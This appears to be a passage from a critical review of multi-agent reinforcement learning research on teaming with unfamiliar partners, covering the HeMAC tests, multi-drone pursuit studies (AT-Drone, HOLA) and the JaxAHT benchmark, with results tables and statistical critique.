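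The researchers compared three ways of training the team. IPPO gave each agent its own network, and shared PPO used one network for the drones and another for the observers. Rotation Policy Training gave each agent three policies, trained with PPO, DQN (a value-based method) and A2C (an actor-critic method), and chose one at random for each episode. The researchers kept only the PPO policies for testing. Each policy trained for 3 million steps, so rotation took 9 million.

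In the test with an unseen teammate, LeRoy and Kolb replaced one randomly chosen agent in each episode with an agent trained with DDQN, a variant of DQN. The table gives mean rewards, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Training method | Without a newcomer | With a DDQN newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 125.1 (141.6) | 129.4 (153.7) |
| Rotation Policy Training | 153.4 (157.4) | 174.5 (180.3) |
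| Shared PPO | −4.2 (24.7) | 6.0 (35.9) |

IPPO agents did no worse with a teammate they had not trained with. LeRoy and Kolb conclude that the agents learned the game rather than their teammates' habits. They suggest that an agent cannot settle on an "arbitrary handshake" with teammates that keep changing as they learn.

That explanation cannot hold in general. Wang and colleagues' IPPO predators also learned alongside changing teammates, but scored 17.0 in self-play and 3.8 with predators from other algorithms. Such drops also occur without a shared network, which LeRoy and Kolb might blame because they think it encourages arbitrary habits. Lanctot and colleagues' laser-tag agents had separate policies and still did much worse with partners from other runs.

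A simpler explanation is that HeMAC needs few conventions. The simulation automatically passes the observers' sightings to the drones, so the team doesn't have to agree on a code, unlike a speaker and listener. The test also replaces only one agent in four, and a skilled newcomer could raise the team's reward. LeRoy and Kolb do not report how well the DDQN agents perform with their own teammates.

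LeRoy and Kolb's comparison with rotation is also inconclusive. They argue that rotation's 45-point lead with a newcomer is not statistically significant because the standard deviations overlap, but standard deviations measure how much the rewards vary, not how precisely the means are estimated. If the deviations are between episodes, about 106 test episodes per method would make a 45-point difference significant for these particular policies. The paper doesn't state the number of episodes or training runs. The lead also doesn't isolate the benefit of varied partners, because rotation led by 28 points without a newcomer and had trained with DQN, a close relative of DDQN.

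The study is therefore compatible with the usual account, in which self-play agents fail with strangers when a task has several competing conventions. It adds a task with distinct roles in which one newcomer apparently did little harm. Shared PPO barely learned the task, so its poor result is not evidence about playing with strangers.

### Pursuit with unfamiliar drones

Work on drone pursuit is closer to predator-prey. *Adaptive Teaming in Multi-Drone Pursuit* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced AT-MDP, later renamed AT-Drone, a framework that covers simulation, training and flights with real drones. Four pursuers chase two or three evaders that fly twice as fast, in an arena measuring 3.6 by 5 metres. The learning algorithm controls two pursuers, and unfamiliar policies control the other two. A pursuer must come within 20 centimetres of an evader to capture it, and the team succeeds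 if it captures every evader.

Some of the unfamiliar partners greedily chase the nearest evader, others follow a rule inspired by animal swarms, and the rest are drones trained by self-play with PPO. The researchers compared MAPPO and population-based training (PBT) with their own method, Open-Ended Population Training (OPT), which looks for partners the learners do badly with and trains with them more often. The table gives success rates in simulation with a random mix of all the unfamiliar partners.

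| Arena | PBT | MAPPO | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 evaders, 3 obstacles | 64.8% | 74.8% | 82.8% |
| 2 evaders, 1 obstacle | 62.4% | 63.2% | 75.6% |
| 2 evaders, 5 obstacles | 54.8% | 58.5% | 67.6% |
| 3 evaders, 5 obstacles | 42.0% | 54.8% | 60.0% |

OPT came first in every arena, which fits the earlier evidence from a cooking game that training with difficult partners helps. But the table has no scores for teams that trained together, so it does not show how many failures unfamiliar partners caused.

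The self-play drones, which Li and colleagues describe as the most challenging partners, were the hardest in the two arenas with one or three obstacles. With five obstacles, all three methods did worst with the greedy drones. In that arena, the hardest of the three, OPT succeeded 31% of the time with greedy drones, 60% with self-play drones and 67% with swarm drones. Greedy drones fly straight at their target, which may be harmless in open space but hazardous in a crowded arena.

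Li and colleagues also added an agent model to MAPPO. In the arena with five obstacles, this raised success from 52.4% to 72.4% with two evaders and from 51.2% to 62.0% with three. In the two less crowded arenas, the gains were 4.4 and 0.4 points. Their figures show the advantage growing as the task gets harder, although they write that it narrows.

These gains probably came from avoiding collisions. Success and collision rates totaled 98% to 100% for both methods in every arena, so nearly every failure seems to have been a collision. In standard particle-world tasks, bumping into a teammate brings at most a penalty, and play continues. With drones, working with an unfamiliar partner depends largely on not colliding with it.

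### New layouts and changing teams

A follow-up, *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026), tested pursuit with new partners and new surroundings at the same time, using simulated and real drones and four-legged robots. Its method, HOLA, builds a population of partners, records how well different groups work together, and then trains more often with partners that contribute less to their groups. In the first set of tests, three pursuers chased two evaders, and two of the pursuers were unfamiliar partners drawn from a pool of four.

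In simulation with the familiar obstacle layout, HOLA succeeded 82% of the time and fictitious co-play 72%, while MAPPO reached no more than 40%. The researchers then replaced the five fixed obstacles with three or four in random positions. HOLA's success rate fell to 44%, fictitious co-play's to 40% and MAPPO's to 35%. Practice with varied partners gave HOLA and fictitious co-play a large advantage over MAPPO in the familiar layout, but most of that advantage disappeared when the layout changed.

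HOLA's lead in the new layouts was also too small to show that it was the best method. PBT came second with 42.7%, a difference of only two episodes out of the 150 used to test each method. The experiment didn't include familiar partners in new layouts, so it can't show whether the new layouts alone caused the drop or whether combining them with new partners was especially difficult. Fictitious co-play had also failed in Jha and colleagues' new kitchens.

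In the second set of tests, pursuers also joined or left during an episode. The table shows HOLA's results in simulation, with one obstacle in the familiar layout and three in the new ones.

| Robots | Capture rate, familiar layout | Capture rate, new layouts | Collision rate, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | about 73% | about 85% | about 14% |
| Four-legged robots | 57.2% | 62.6% | 33.0% |

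HOLA's capture rates were higher in new layouts than in familiar ones, probably because the new layouts were easier. Li and colleagues explain that three obstacles give the pursuers more places to corner an evader, and most of the other methods improved there too. The higher rates therefore don't show that HOLA itself works better in unfamiliar surroundings. On the four-legged robots, MAPPO had a slightly lower collision rate than HOLA in the new layouts (31.8%), but its capture rate was also about 6 percentage points lower.

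Both drone projects ran policies on real robots. In 2025, the researchers flew small Crazyflie drones and described one case in the hardest arena, where two learners and two unfamiliar self-play drones caught all three evaders. In 2026, they used Crazyflie drones and four-legged robots with new partners in new surroundings, without training the pursuit policies further. These demonstrations show that the policies can work outside simulation, but neither paper gives a success rate for these tests, so the gap between simulation and hardware is still unmeasured.

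The hardware tests also kept some of the simplifications of particle worlds. Motion-capture cameras tracked every robot's position, so the learned policies did not have to find teammates in camera images. Computers outside the robots ran the pursuit policies, and separate controllers handled flying and walking. The policies still had to work despite real delays and imperfect movement. The 2025 paper lists the lack of onboard perception as a limitation.

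### Do the same methods win everywhere?

The ranking of training methods changed even within the 2026 robot experiments. PBT ranked second in new layouts with a fixed team, but its capture rate stayed below 40% when drone teams changed during an episode. Comparing methods across papers is harder, because differences in code, tuning and test partners can also affect which method performs best.

*JaxAHT* (September 2026) removes many of those differences. It provides shared implementations and test teammates for foraging, Overcooked and the card game Hanabi. The researchers tried up to 140 settings per algorithm on each task and chose the best using a separate set of validation teammates. They compared methods of the same type with equal amounts of training and five seeds. They divided each return by an estimated best-response return.

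No method was best on every task. ROTATE, fictitious co-play and CoMeDi were the strongest overall, and each came first on at least one task. CoMeDi trains partners to follow different conventions while discouraging them from sabotaging unfamiliar teammates. Fictitious co-play did well even though its weaknesses had motivated several of the newer methods. The researchers suggest that earlier comparisons may have controlled less carefully for computing effort.

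COLE, a two-player relative of HOLA, was one of the weakest methods. Like HOLA, it uses a graph of how well partners work together to choose which ones to train with. It did best with teammates trained by IPPO, which suggests that its population contained mainly the conventions that ordinary training finds. HOLA builds its first population differently and works with larger teams, so it may not share this weakness, but its good results in pursuit are not enough to recommend the graph-based approach for other tasks.

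The benefit of agent models also varied by task. In foraging, LIAM and MeLIBA did about as well as PPO without an agent model, but they did markedly worse in a small version of Hanabi. In Overcooked, MeLIBA did substantially better than PPO. The researchers attribute this to the cooks' different roles, since a cook who carries onions needs a different partner from one who delivers dishes. Where PPO's memory was enough to adapt to teammates, an extra prediction task may have interfered with learning to earn reward.

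That explanation fits some of the particle-world evidence, because POAM's agent model helped in predator-prey, where the right moment to attack depends on the teammates. However, *JaxAHT* does not include particle worlds or any other continuous-control task, so its rankings might not apply to them.

Methods that first generate a fixed population of partners did notably worse in foraging on a 12 × 12 grid than on a 7 × 7 grid, despite their larger training budgets. Methods that train the learner and its partners together did about equally well on both. This may be because a fixed population that covers most useful behaviours in a small world misses many of them in a larger one.

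The benchmark also showed that estimated best-response scores can be too low. The researchers trained a separate PPO agent with each test teammate to estimate the highest possible return, but agents trained with many partners sometimes did better with that teammate than the PPO agent did. Some teammates are hard to learn with from scratch, and experience with others can help. The researchers raised their estimates to match the best returns they had seen. Methods such as BRDiv and ROTATE also use best responses during training, so poor estimates could distort their choice of partners.

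Large comparisons of this kind now take much less computing time. *JaxAHT* trained LIAM with 300 seeds in about two hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 202 hours using the older code. Full Hanabi still required too much computation for the search over settings. Particle worlds require little enough for a similar study, which could test whether the methods that do best in kitchens and card games also do best when teammates have to coordinate their movements.
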